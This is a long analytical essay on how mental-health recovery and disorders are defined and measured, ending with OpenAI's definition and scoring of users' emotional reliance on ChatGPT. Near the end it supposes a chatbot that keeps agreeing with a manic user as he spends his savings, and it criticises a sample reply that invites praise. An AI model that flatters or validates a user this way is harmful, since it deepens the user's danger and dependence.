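While some researchers built recovery scales, others tried to work out what those scales should cover. Leamy and colleagues (2011), in *Conceptual framework for personal recovery in mental health*, searched more than 5,000 papers and combined the accounts of recovery in 97 of them. They found five recurring processes: connectedness, hope, identity, meaning and empowerment (CHIME). Papers about Black and minority ethnic service users gave more weight to spirituality and stigma, and some described recovery as something a community does together, which is hard to measure with a scale that scores individuals.

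Relief from symptoms is not one of the five CHIME processes. Lucy Johnstone, a clinical psychologist, says in a comment on Mad in America that the CHIME themes are more or less the opposite of what people hear about themselves when they get a psychiatric diagnosis. Researchers now use CHIME to judge recovery scales, and Williams and colleagues cite a review in which the QPR had the best spread of items across the five processes. But CHIME is a professional summary of published research, so it leaves out anything service users told researchers that the researchers didn't think was worth publishing.

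With scales for both kinds of recovery, researchers could check whether the two go together. Van Eck and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between Clinical and Personal Recovery in Patients With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, pooled the results of 37 studies and found a correlation of −0.21 between symptom severity and personal recovery. People with worse symptoms tended to report less recovery, but differences in symptoms accounted for only about 4% of the differences in recovery scores. With a link this weak, many people could be like the woman who has a job and friends and often hears voices, and many others could be free of symptoms but have no sense of purpose.

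The correlation was weaker for delusions and hallucinations (−0.20) than for low mood and anxiety (−0.34). A research programme in the north of England found a similar pattern. Morrison, Law and colleagues (2016) report in *Psychological approaches to understanding and promoting recovery in psychosis and bipolar disorder* that negative emotions, self-esteem and hope predicted how far people judged themselves recovered, both at the time and later. Hallucinations and delusions mattered only indirectly, through the negative emotions that went with them. This is close to what voice-hearers had been saying for years, that the trouble with a voice is often the misery it causes rather than hearing it.

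A less favorable explanation is that the QPR may partly measure mood or general well-being. Several of its statements, such as feeling better about oneself or finding time for things one enjoys, would also suit a mood questionnaire. Williams and colleagues found that changes in QPR scores over a year correlated at 0.40 with changes on a general well-being scale. The correlations are good evidence that personal recovery differs from the absence of psychotic symptoms, but weaker evidence that the scales capture everything the movement meant by recovery. For example, a contented patient with no say over her treatment could score well on the 15-item QPR.

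The REFOCUS trial used the scale, the QPR, as its main outcome. For a year, trainers coached staff in community mental health teams to ask about patients' values, build on their strengths and support goals the patients had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned 27 teams to this programme or to usual care. They assessed 403 patients with psychosis at the start and 297 a year later. Slade, Bird and colleagues reported in 2015 that the programme had made no difference to the total QPR score, which averaged 40.2 out of 60 for patients in the trained teams and 40.6 for those in the others. Staff in the trained teams did think their patients were functioning better and had fewer unmet needs.

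So a programme designed to promote personal recovery had some success by staff ratings but failed by the patients' own. Staff who have spent a year learning to notice strengths may see more of them, which is one reason to trust the patients' scores. But the patients' scale may also respond too slowly. Williams and colleagues, using data from the same trial, warned that nobody knew how much recovery scores normally change in a year, or how large a change would matter to a patient. Patients of the teams that took part most fully scored higher on the QPR's interpersonal subscale than patients of the least active teams. The recommended short version drops all five statements in that subscale, so it would be poor at detecting the benefit if the training mainly helped patients in their dealings with other people.

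Morrison and colleagues also found no effect on the QPR in a trial of guided self-help. That trial is weak evidence either way, because participants could choose their treatment, only three of the 89 agreed to random assignment, and about a third had dropped out by the final assessment.

### How recovery became a reason to discharge people

By the time of these trials, many service users had come to distrust the word. In 2014 Slade, Amering and colleagues, among them a colleague of William Anthony's at the Boston centre, listed seven misuses in *Uses and abuses of recovery*:

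- treating recovery as merely the latest model
- claiming that it doesn't apply to "my" patients
- believing that services can make people recover through effective treatment
- believing that compulsory detention and treatment aid recovery
- taking a recovery orientation to mean closing services
- equating recovery with being independent and normal
- expecting people to recover before they can contribute to society

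Deegan had argued against several of these in 1988, including the ideal of independence. Her word had entered national policy, and officials and clinicians were now using it to support views she had rejected.

Slade and colleagues wanted to save the idea of recovery from its misuses. Recovery in the Bin, a British collective of service users and survivors, is less sure it is worth saving. "Bin" is slang for a mental hospital, so the name can mean recovery inside one or recovery thrown away. An essay in Mad in America describes the group's eighteen principles, starting with a demand that services not put anyone under unnecessary pressure to recover. Members call themselves "unrecovered" without shame, and they think poverty, bad housing and racism keep people unwell. Many services use a chart called the Recovery Star, on which patients rate things like their living skills and how well they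 manage their mental health. The group drew an "unrecovery star" whose points include poverty, homophobia and trauma. A woman who can't sleep because she is about to lose her flat would get a low score for self-management on the Recovery Star, while the unrecovery star would record the threat of eviction.

The essay's most serious charge is that services use recovery to get rid of patients. An unnamed senior manager says the National Health Service (NHS) is short of money and has to discharge people who still need help. Staff sometimes send them to a recovery college, which runs short courses on subjects such as managing a diagnosis or finding a flat, so that they leave with something. A patient who then gets worse may conclude that she failed the course.

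Jamie Hacker Hughes, a psychologist with bipolar disorder, once ran a service in the NHS talking-therapy programme for depression and anxiety. He describes how it sorted patients by cut-off scores on a few questionnaires and discharged those who counted as "in recovery". Under the programme's standard rule, a patient who arrives with a depression score of 11 out of 27 and leaves with 9 can count as recovered, provided her anxiety score is also below its threshold. For years the NHS target was for half of the patients who finished treatment to recover in this sense. Because these scores measure symptoms, this is clinical recovery, and the cut-offs came from psychotherapy research, not from the survivor movement. But patients and the public hear the same word for clinical recovery and for the movement's idea of recovery. A service can describe recovery as a personal journey in its brochure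 and then end treatment because a patient's scores have fallen below the cut-offs.

A personal definition can turn into such a number through steps that each look reasonable. A government makes recovery its goal, so services must show that they promote it. To compare services, officials need a standard score, which a conversation about someone's own goals does not produce. Williams and colleagues suggested that the QPR might help to benchmark services, and noted that a new English scheme for paying by results could make outcome measurement routine. The service users who helped to build the QPR had asked staff not to rely on totals alone, but a payment scheme would use only the totals. Once money depends on the score, managers have an incentive to decide what counts as success, as would an AI company that scored its own chatbot for harm. Because managers also have waiting lists, a patient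 who has passed the threshold is the obvious person to discharge, even if she says she still needs help.

The American team that refused to build a measure in 2003 had predicted roughly this, but the evidence that it happened is mostly testimony. The essay has no figures for how many people lost a service this way, and its examples involve symptom questionnaires and courses rather than the QPR. Underfunded services would have discharged people early even without the word "recovery", but the word let them present the discharge as the patient's achievement. Similarly, *Rediscovering Recovery* describes the recovery paradigm as a framework that justified closing whole residential services in several Western countries over recent decades.

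Some former patients have the opposite complaint. One reader replied to the essay that he had recovered, and that he disliked language that describes people as forever "in recovery."

### Co-optation without bad intentions

In *Two Birds, One Stone*, a group of American mental health professionals accuse their own profession of a "well-intentioned theft" of recovery from the activists. Professionals adopted the parts of the idea that their jobs allowed. Researchers had to define recovery in order to study it, and officials had to fit it into the system's existing rules on money, law and risk. Early activists had rejected diagnosis altogether, but professionals kept the diagnoses and changed the phrasing, from "a schizophrenic" to "a person with schizophrenia". Activists had also wanted to learn by trial and error, which was hard to fit into services that try to keep risk to a minimum.

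Sympathy made this easier. In the 2003 Psychiatric News discussion, the Harvard psychiatrist James Sabin said that much of what consumers were asking for resembled what his best teachers taught him in training. He meant it as praise, but a psychiatrist who hears a challenge as a reminder of good practice has little reason to give up authority. *Two Birds, One Stone* proposes that professionals call their own reforms "patient-centred care", as the rest of medicine does, and give the word "recovery" back. The proposal's supporters admit it may be more symbolic than substantive, and it would not return any money or legal power.

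In *PPI in psychiatry and the problem of knowledge*, Rose and Beresford (2024), both long active in user-led research, think that patient and public involvement (PPI) transformed nothing. The British health department set up an advisory body on PPI in research in 1986 and made it a full, well-funded national programme in 1996. Applicants for the department's research funds had to explain how they would involve patients. The main national programme eventually closed, and by then it mainly wrote plain-English summaries of other people's studies.

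They trace the failure to what psychiatric researchers count as knowledge. In the usual ranking of medical evidence, systematic reviews and randomised trials are at the top, and participatory research does not appear at all. Funders follow the ranking, so researchers who want grants design trials. The patients they involve can comment on a leaflet but not on whether a trial was the right way to answer the question. These methods also rest on the assumption that mental illness is a disorder inside an individual. Survivors who thought their distress came from poverty, violence or treatment itself could join a research team but had no way to test that assumption.

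Rose and Beresford give the example of a 2019 review of "recovery narratives" whose advisory group of people with lived experience took no part in analysing the papers. The review assumed that recovery is a good thing and left out the people whom Recovery in the Bin calls the unrecovered.

Psychiatric survivors were also in a weaker position than other disabled people. The disabled people's movement built its own organisations and theory, the social model, which holds that society disables people by the way it treats their impairments. Survivors often could not leave the psychiatric system, needed hospitals' cooperation to meet the patients inside, and drew on the system's budgets for involvement. They were also asking for a role in producing knowledge, which their diagnosis seemed to disqualify them from because it cast doubt on their reasoning.

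Their article is an argument by two participants rather than a survey of the field, and Rose's own work is partly evidence against it. Her team changed how a major trial defined a good ward, using standard statistics. But the first paper on a measure of this kind spent five years in peer review, and later versions of the method start with professionals' views, so clinicians again frame the questions. Although VOICE gave patients a say in how to judge a ward, it didn't change diagnosis, and psychiatrists still decided who belonged there.

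### What patients gained anyway

Defenders of the official recovery policies can accept much of this and still argue that services improved. Slade and colleagues followed their list of abuses with ten practices that have research support, including peer support workers, recovery colleges and help with finding ordinary paid work. The evidence for help with finding work is strong. In a trial in six European cities, Burns and colleagues (2007) found that 55% of patients with severe mental illness who received it worked for at least a day, compared with 28% of those in conventional vocational services. Employment was never only the survivors' goal, since most clinical definitions of recovery include it too, but the older pessimism about schizophrenia gave staff little reason to look for jobs for patients.

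Training can also change what staff write down. Gilburt, Slade and colleagues (2013), in *Promoting recovery-oriented practice in mental health services*, studied a programme offered to 383 staff in 22 teams. They compared the care plans of 400 of the teams' patients with those of 300 patients in a neighbouring region, before the training and three months after it. The trained teams' plans changed much more, in content and in who was responsible for each action. The study was not randomised, and a care plan shows what staff intend to do rather than what a patient's life is like. The REFOCUS results, which came from asking patients, are a reason for caution about how much such changes in paperwork achieve.

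Morrison and colleagues had a more encouraging result in a trial of 67 people recently diagnosed with bipolar disorder. They randomly assigned participants to usual care or to a talking therapy built around each patient's own recovery goals. A year later, the therapy group scored significantly higher on a recovery questionnaire designed for people with the condition. By fifteen months, 12 people in that group had relapsed, compared with 20 in usual care. The trial was small, and a third of the participants had dropped out by the one-year assessment. But the therapy group did better by both the patients' standard and the clinicians', so a service does not always have to choose between them.

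There is much less evidence for recovery policy as a whole. In *Recovery-Oriented Systems of Care*, Davidson, Rowe and colleagues (2021) support organising entire services around recovery, but acknowledge that the idea has been influential without being empirically evaluated. The good results come from particular practices that a team can carry out and a researcher can observe. A mission statement about hope costs less than any of these practices, and a department can adopt one without hiring any peer workers.

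The ward study is the best evidence that detained patients benefited. After the staff training, their VOICE ratings improved by 0.48 of a standard deviation, while those of voluntary patients hardly changed. Nurses learned new ways of talking with patients, partly from a service user who helped teach the course, and some wards started groups for people who hear voices. The detained patients trusted the staff more, although they still could not leave without permission.

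## Service users and the definition of disorder

The detained patients on those wards could rate their care, but they had no say over the diagnoses that had helped to put them there. Diagnosis is also a closer parallel to the dispute over chatbots than recovery is. Recovery is a goal, and two people can pursue different versions of it without conflict. "Disorder" and "harm" mean that something is wrong, so somebody has to decide who has the problem and who doesn't. An insurer may pay for one woman's treatment because she meets the criteria and refuse another who is one symptom short.

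Most definitions of mental disorder come from two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the DSM, whose fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases, whose eleventh revision, ICD-11, is the standard for health reporting in the WHO's 194 member states. Both organisations asked for service users' views during these revisions.

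### Thirteen thousand comments

Between 2010 and 2012 the association posted its draft criteria online three times and invited anyone to comment, including patients and their relatives. Dx Revision Watch's *DSM-5 Round up* gives the association's own counts of about 8,600 responses in the first round, 2,100 in the second and 2,298 in the third. Thirteen work groups, each responsible for a family of diagnoses, were to read them all. People commenting in the last round did not have the results of the field trials, which tested how reliable and useful the new criteria were.

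Commenters disagreed with one another. Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Work Groups Assess Thousands of Comments* reports that one group alone received nearly 2,000 comments in the first round, many of them opposing its plan to merge Asperger's disorder into autism spectrum disorder. Some people feared losing insurance cover, and others valued the identity the diagnosis gave them. Many transgender people wanted the association to drop the diagnosis that applied to them, but other commenters, including advocates for transgender people, wanted to keep it because it gave access to health services.

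Two psychiatrists who chaired the groups responsible for obsessive-compulsive and related conditions give the fullest account of how comments affected decisions. In *Patient advocacy and DSM-5*, Stein and Phillips (2013) describe hundreds of patients and advocates asking for skin picking and hoarding to be recognised as disorders. Patients disagreed about "trichotillomania", the technical term for compulsive hair pulling. Some found "mania" insulting and inaccurate, while others thought "hair pulling disorder" sounded too casual for a medical condition.

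| Issue | What commenters said | What DSM-5 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Merging Asperger's disorder into autism | Many opposed it | One merged diagnosis |
| Skin picking and hoarding | Hundreds wanted them recognised | Two new disorders |
| The name "trichotillomania" | Advocates disagreed | Both names, one in brackets |
| Tourette's disorder | Advocates wanted it kept apart from anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders | Listed with neurodevelopmental disorders |
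| Hair pulling listed beside obsessive-compulsive disorder | Advocates feared patients would get the wrong treatment | Listed there anyway |
| Cognitive deficits as a criterion for schizophrenia | Some suggested adding them | Not a criterion |

Patients had the most effect on names, where Stein and Phillips say there was no scientific data to go on, and on new diagnoses that the experts already favoured. They also supported one change to a threshold. A sizeable minority of people with chronic, distressing hair pulling did not meet all the old criteria, so the group, which had a study to support the change, proposed looser ones, and commenters strongly agreed. The chairs' account describes no case in which patients changed a threshold against the experts' judgement.

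The skin-picking campaign also complicates any comparison with the survivor movement, because these patients were asking psychiatrists for a diagnosis. Without one, it is harder to get treatment or be taken seriously. People who feel a chatbot has harmed them may want a diagnosis too.

### Who had a vote

After the comment rounds, the work groups sent their final proposals to a task force and two review committees, and the association's Board of Trustees made the final decision. In *Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision*, Gagné‐Julien and Friesen (2026) examined whether patients took part at each stage. There were none on the work groups, although the association had opened these to psychologists and social workers. Its leaders thought that "patient-subjective data" conflicted with a scientific and objective process. The task force had one patient representative,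 James McNulty, a former president of NAMI, the relatives' organisation. People outside the association cannot tell how many of the comments came from patients, or what most of the work groups did with the comments.

Those who wanted to leave patients out argued that classification is a science. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who had led the work on DSM-III, called proposals to include them "politically correct nonsense". But Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) quotes Spitzer explaining that a diagnosis of depression requires five symptoms because four seemed too few and six too many. A guess like that may work well enough in a clinic, but it is hard to see why only psychiatrists should be allowed to make it.

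The same article gives an example of public opinion moving a diagnostic threshold. Prolonged grief disorder, a recent addition to the manual, can be diagnosed only once twelve months have passed since the death. The psychiatrists reportedly chose a longer period than the research supported because they expected a public backlash. If so, bereaved people and their sympathisers influenced the threshold without sitting on any committee.

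Another proposal, "attenuated psychosis syndrome", would have extended diagnosis to people with mild psychotic symptoms who might go on to develop a full disorder. According to *Values and DSM-5*, all twelve members of the work group that proposed it were active schizophrenia researchers. A young man told that he may be becoming psychotic could get help early, or he could spend years afraid of an illness that never comes. William Carpenter, who chaired the group, did not accept that this risk was one of labelling. "Doctors don't label," he told The Hospitalist, though he conceded that there could still be stigma. The association eventually listed the syndrome as a condition for further study.

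### What service users said about ICD-11

The WHO took a more systematic approach. In *Perspectives on the INternational CLassification of Diseases, 11th Revision (ICD-11)*, Hackmann, Balhara and colleagues (2019) describe the INCLUDE study as the first to systematically collect service users' views on a major diagnostic manual. Service users, researchers and clinicians designed and ran the study together in Britain, India and the United States.

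They held 30 focus groups with 127 service users and, as a check, five more with 30 clinicians in Britain and India. Each group spent one to two hours on a single diagnosis, reading the WHO's draft alongside a summary in everyday language. The British and Indian groups covered schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression, generalised anxiety disorder and personality disorder, and the American groups covered only the first three. Some of the numbers were very small, with only ten people discussing personality disorder.

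Participants most often complained that the draft described what an observer sees and left out what it is like to have the condition. People with schizophrenia wanted the draft to mention fear, anger, trouble with memory and the difficulty of explaining themselves to others. Some objected to "disorganised" and "bizarre" because behaviour that looks random may follow a pattern that matters a great deal to the person. One person diagnosed with a personality disorder hated "maladaptive", calling it somebody else's judgement on an adaptation that a person had needed to survive. An American participant thought "retardation", which in depression means slowed movement and thought, implied that patients were helpless.

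Such gaps in vocabulary can affect treatment. *Psychosis Outside the Box*, a user-led project that collects experiences missing from the standard checklist, includes the story of a woman diagnosed with schizophrenia at eighteen. She told her doctor that surfaces changed texture under her hands. The doctor knew she had never taken drugs but referred her to a substance use centre. She gradually learned to describe her experiences in clinical terms that did not fit them.

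At least one objection in the INCLUDE study was not a reason to change the criteria. The draft for bipolar disorder listed a "decreased need for sleep", and some American participants said they had needed sleep but couldn't get it. Clinicians deliberately distinguish needing less sleep from being unable to sleep, since many people who have never been manic sleep badly. Adding insomnia to the criteria might reflect more patients' experience but make the diagnosis less precise.

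ICD-11 grades personality disorder by severity, partly in the hope of reducing stigma. Participants also warned that people graded "mild" might act more ill to get care, and one described a new "stigma of not being ill enough". People who have had to ask for care are well placed to predict how patients would respond to a severity threshold.

The team sent its recommendations to the WHO, which had set up a process to consider them. Hackmann and colleagues do not report that any wording changed as a result. Health ministers approved ICD-11 in May 2019, and the WHO published the detailed manual for clinicians, *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders*, in 2024. In a 2024 editorial in World Psychiatry, Kestel and Reed wrote that the manual systematically incorporated service users' perspectives. Geoffrey Reed had managed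 the revision for the WHO and co-authored the INCLUDE study, so he was partly assessing his own work. ICD-11 kept at least one term that had confused participants, "neurovegetative", which it uses for a group of depressive symptoms such as changes in sleep, appetite and energy.

The INCLUDE research was co-produced, but its participants were only consulted about the manual, which other people had drafted. Psychologists, by contrast, gained seats alongside psychiatrists on ICD-11's decision-making bodies, a change Maercker (2022) welcomes in *The ICD-11 Diagnoses in the Mental Health Field*.

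### Gaming disorder

ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, which is the nearest existing model for a diagnosis of chatbot dependence because it concerns the use of a technology. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* describes a four-year WHO consultation that led to the definition. A person with gaming disorder can't control their gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and activities, and carries on despite the damage, normally for at least twelve months. The number of hours is not a criterion. A student who plays for six hours a day but stops for exams and sees his friends does not have the disorder, while one who plays just as much, has repeatedly tried to cut down and has failed his course may have it.

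Supporters of the gaming disorder diagnosis, including members of Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists, expected it to help people get treatment. Others worried that it would treat normal play as illness. *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* summarises the supporters' reply that most players would never meet the criteria and need not be affected.

In 2017 Espen Aarseth, who studies games, and more than twenty other scholars published a paper asking the WHO to withdraw its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. They accepted that some people have serious problems with gaming but doubted that these amounted to a new disorder. They considered the research poor and the criteria too close to those for drugs and gambling. Thinking about a game all day, for example, may just be part of a hobby, even though thinking about heroin all day is probably a sign of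 trouble. They also feared that anxious adults would have healthy children treated, and that once the diagnosis existed researchers would look for cases of it and stop asking where normal play ends. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, still describe the diagnosis's validity and its applicability across cultures as contested.

Like the scholars, trade associations for the games industry opposed the diagnosis on the ground that too little was known. Their obvious commercial motive does not make the objection wrong, and the scholars had made a detailed case for it. But the motive makes the objection harder for an outsider to judge, because a company protecting its sales and a researcher worried about false positives can make the same argument.

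Players themselves were much less prominent. Supporters of the diagnosis spoke for players who were suffering, and critics spoke for the healthy majority. Anyone could comment on the ICD-11 drafts, which had been online since 2014 according to *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter*, but commenters had no vote. The INCLUDE study would have been a natural place to ask people who had sought help for gaming whether the criteria fitted their experience, but gaming disorder was not one of the five diagnoses it covered.

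### Goals and thresholds

Service users changed the aims of services more than they changed who counts as ill. National policies adopted their version of recovery. In diagnosis, they influenced some names, supported new categories that experts already wanted, and criticised descriptions, but had little visible effect on the criteria.

Part of the reason is that the American commission of 2003 could leave room for two meanings of recovery as a goal, but a diagnostic threshold has to be the same for everyone it applies to. When patients disagree about where it should be, as they did over Asperger's disorder, any decision overrules some of them. The rules of evidence also favour professionals. Anyone may now propose a change to the DSM, but they must supply data on the proposal's validity, reliability and usefulness, which few patients' groups could afford to collect.

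Gagné‐Julien and Friesen discuss a respectable argument for this arrangement from the philosopher Sam Fellowes. He points out that a classification depends on knowing how symptoms cluster across many people and many diagnoses, which someone doesn't learn from living with one condition. Gagné‐Julien and Friesen reply that patients would add to this expertise without replacing it, and that some scientific decisions need patients' judgement. For example, a voice that comforts someone and a voice that torments her may look the same on a checklist, and she is the person who can say which one is a symptom worth treating. They propose putting at least two people with relevant lived experience on every DSM review committee, and creating a separate committee made up entirely of such people. They leave open whether the separate committee should have a veto.

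In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published plans for the next DSM that promise patients a larger role. Christensen's *Radical changes could be coming to 'psychiatry's bible'* reports that the association will invite people with lived experience to sit on its committees and help shape the descriptions of their diagnoses. If they can vote on criteria, they will have more power than any patient had over DSM-5. So far the association's leaders have been more specific about what patients could contribute than about whether they will vote. On its podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders*, one leader said patients could help with, for example, measures of functioning and quality of life, and another described focus groups whose answers the association would analyse.

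## How OpenAI and its clinicians defined emotional reliance

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model, partly to discourage what it calls emotional reliance. It explained the change publicly more than three weeks later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). An AI company can define a harm and apply that definition to hundreds of millions of people before announcing it, whereas the American Psychiatric Association takes years to revise a diagnosis and posts its drafts for comment.

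### Who drafted it and who reviewed it

OpenAI describes a five-step process in which it maps possible harms, begins to measure them, asks outside mental health and safety experts to review its definitions and policies, changes the model or product, and measures again. The experts therefore reviewed definitions the company had already drafted.

The process produces detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and give good and bad ways for the model to respond. The one for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. As with gaming disorder, hours of use alone don't determine whether a pattern is worrying. A widow who talks to ChatGPT every night and still sees her friends would count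 as healthy, while a student who drops his friends and misses work to keep talking would not. A man who had no friends to begin with is harder to classify, because his attachment may be exclusive without having harmed the rest of his life.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, out of a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of four jobs:

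- writing ideal responses to prompts about mental health
- devising clinical analyses of the model's responses
- rating the safety of responses from different models
- giving general guidance on OpenAI's approach

Most of this work was about how ChatGPT should reply rather than which users have a problem. OpenAI reports that clinicians confirmed its choice of focus areas, but it gives no example of a clinician changing the criterion and does not say that any clinician could have blocked it. The clinicians' role counts as consultation on the scale of participation set out earlier.

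Users had a smaller part, as a source of data. OpenAI lists "user research" in the second step, along with test results and data from real conversations, as a way to find out where risks arise. It does not describe that research, and it gives affected users no role in the third step, when outsiders check the definitions.

### What the definition does once it exists

The taxonomy first affects how the model replies. In OpenAI's published example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier or better. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objects to the question, since a chatbot meant to reduce someone's dependence probably shouldn't ask for a compliment. The example is also flawed because the user has only stated a preference,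 with no sign of lost friends or neglected duties, yet gets the reply designed for emotional reliance. Some users would reject that category altogether.

OpenAI then uses the same taxonomy to grade the model. It published three measures of improvement, which differ in who judged the model and which older model it was compared with.

| What OpenAI measured | Who or what judged | Older model | Result |
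|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Automated graders | GPT-5, August 2025 | 97% compliant, up from 50% |
| 507 responses in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired answers |
| Recent real conversations | OpenAI's own estimate | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 80% fewer non-compliant responses |

The jump from 50% to 97% looks larger than it should. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the test around cases that existing models were handling badly, so the older model was bound to do poorly. Language models graded whether each reply broke OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence, which isn't unreasonable in itself. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports that an automated judge agreed with human experts in 83.3% of the cases reviewed.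 But a score of 97% means only that the new model nearly always followed the policy, and the test didn't measure whether any user became less dependent.

The clinicians' ratings are a better check because people made them, though a 42% drop still leaves 58% as many undesired answers as before. Across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two raters who each called half the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were about midway between that and full agreement.

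OpenAI published an estimate, based on the taxonomy, that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Platformer put weekly users at more than 800 million in October 2025, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

That number is much less certain than it looks. Heightened attachment is a weaker condition than exclusive attachment that harms some part of the user's life, so the 1.2 million may include many people whose lives are going well. The software also has access only to conversations, so it can detect that a woman has stopped seeing her sister because of ChatGPT only if she mentions it.

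Detectors for rare conditions also raise many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users have the problem, and a detector catches 14 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 114 people, about 100 of them wrongly. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, and it warned that the estimates could change materially as it revised its taxonomies and methods.

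OpenAI uses the same taxonomy to train the model, grade it and produce the count, so an error in the taxonomy could go unnoticed. If the taxonomy wrongly treated contented users as a problem, a model that learned to discourage them would score higher. Finding the error would require a second standard, such as whether the flagged users themselves think anything is wrong. The eating disorder researchers compared two standards in this way.

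OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how emotional reliance is defined. Platformer observes that the company wants some distressed users to depend less on ChatGPT emotionally, while it works to make everyone depend on it more for work and entertainment. Under a narrow definition, those two aims would rarely conflict.

### A definition borrowed from human couples

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) soon cited OpenAI's 0.15% estimate as evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of, "pathological emotional dependence" on chatbots. OpenAI had claimed only that the users in its estimate might be unusually attached. The report was meant for governments, and more than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

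Bengio and colleagues use a different definition from OpenAI's. They define emotional dependence as intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought and feeling such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings. They cite *Concept of Affective Dependence and Validation of an Affective Dependence Scale* (Sirvent-Ruiz, Moral-Jiménez and colleagues, 2022), which developed a short questionnaire about dependence between people.

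The research behind that questionnaire is mostly about romantic partners. *Problematic Love Behaviors and Correlated Factors*, a review, treats emotional dependence as one of several unhealthy forms of love and finds that most studies of it come from Spain or other Spanish-speaking countries. *Emotional Dependence and Narcissism in Couple Relationships* used an earlier scale alongside measures of a partner's narcissism and psychological abuse. *I Can't Do without You*, a review of treatments, reports that dependent people often choose partners who are self-centred, rejecting or unavailable.

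Unlike a human partner, a chatbot answers at any hour and rarely rejects anyone. Submission is also hard to define when the chatbot mostly does what the user tells it to. Craving and self-deception apply more easily to chatbot use. The borrowed definition may therefore describe some chatbot users well, but evidence from couples can't show that.

Bengio and colleagues also left out a condition that Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues state at the start of their abstract, which is that some emotional dependence on others is normal and becomes pathological only if it causes excessive suffering to the person and to those close to them. Applying this condition can lead to a different conclusion than applying OpenAI's criterion. A man who gives up his friends for ChatGPT and feels fine about it would fit OpenAI's description but might not be suffering. Another man might keep his friendships and his job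 while his attachment makes him and his family miserable. He would fit the Spanish researchers' definition of dependence better than the first man, although his attachment isn't exclusive.

Other researchers have begun to adapt such questionnaires for AI. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a 2026 study of adolescents, took its questions on craving from a scale for close relationships and replaced the romantic partner with AI. The researchers reworded questions that still sounded too romantic, and five experts rated the result as relevant and clear. The experts' approval makes it likely that teenagers will understand the questions, but it is not evidence that craving a chatbot harms them the way craving an unkind partner does.

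### From October 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests and published scores for later models. The first of these scores appeared sixteen days after the earlier addendum, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model. This one also included new scores for the two versions of GPT-5 already tested.

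| Model | Score in October 2025 | Score in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 |

A score of 1 would mean no disallowed replies. The August model's failure rate was 49% in the first document and 31% in the second, so the test or its grading had probably changed. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, but someone who read only the first document would think the October update achieved more than the second suggests.

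GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI describes as more conversational, had a failure rate of 5.5%, compared with 1.4% for the model it replaced. A friendlier manner may encourage attachment, though the card includes no test of this explanation. The slower GPT-5.1 Thinking did a little worse than its predecessor on the difficult test conversations but better in early measurements of real use. OpenAI explains that the test conversations are close to a worst case, and that they are usually very long and already contain bad replies from older models.

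The advisers have remained professionals. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) names two groups of advisers, the network of clinicians and a Council on Well-Being and AI. The eight members OpenAI named when it announced the council in October 2025 were all specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. The same update reports that a California court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, and that more cases were expected. OpenAI was therefore defining harm to users while some users and families were suing it.

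OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a broader test that the company released in September 2026. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, and OpenAI lists respect for people's agency among the things such conversations require. The announcement has a section on understanding users' perspectives, which suggests the company had at least begun to ask for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, has a section on the new test next to one on tests with simulated users.

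By then more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them were still unusually attached, that would be 1.5 million people. But the models had changed several times since OpenAI made its estimate, so the true share could be higher or lower.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic instead tells Claude to consider whether a user would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. Claude may give emotional support but should also help the person find other sources of it. A user who is content with her reliance has a stronger position under this standard than under OpenAI's, because her considered view is supposed to count. But Claude applies the standard for her by guessing what she would think, and Anthropic trains Claude to make that guess.

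### Why clinicians might be the right people to decide

Some users can't judge the danger they are in. A man in a manic episode may feel better than he ever has and insist that the chatbot is helping him. If his view alone decided whether it was harming him, the chatbot should keep agreeing with him even as he spent his savings. This may be his first episode, whereas a psychiatrist has seen how such episodes tend to end.

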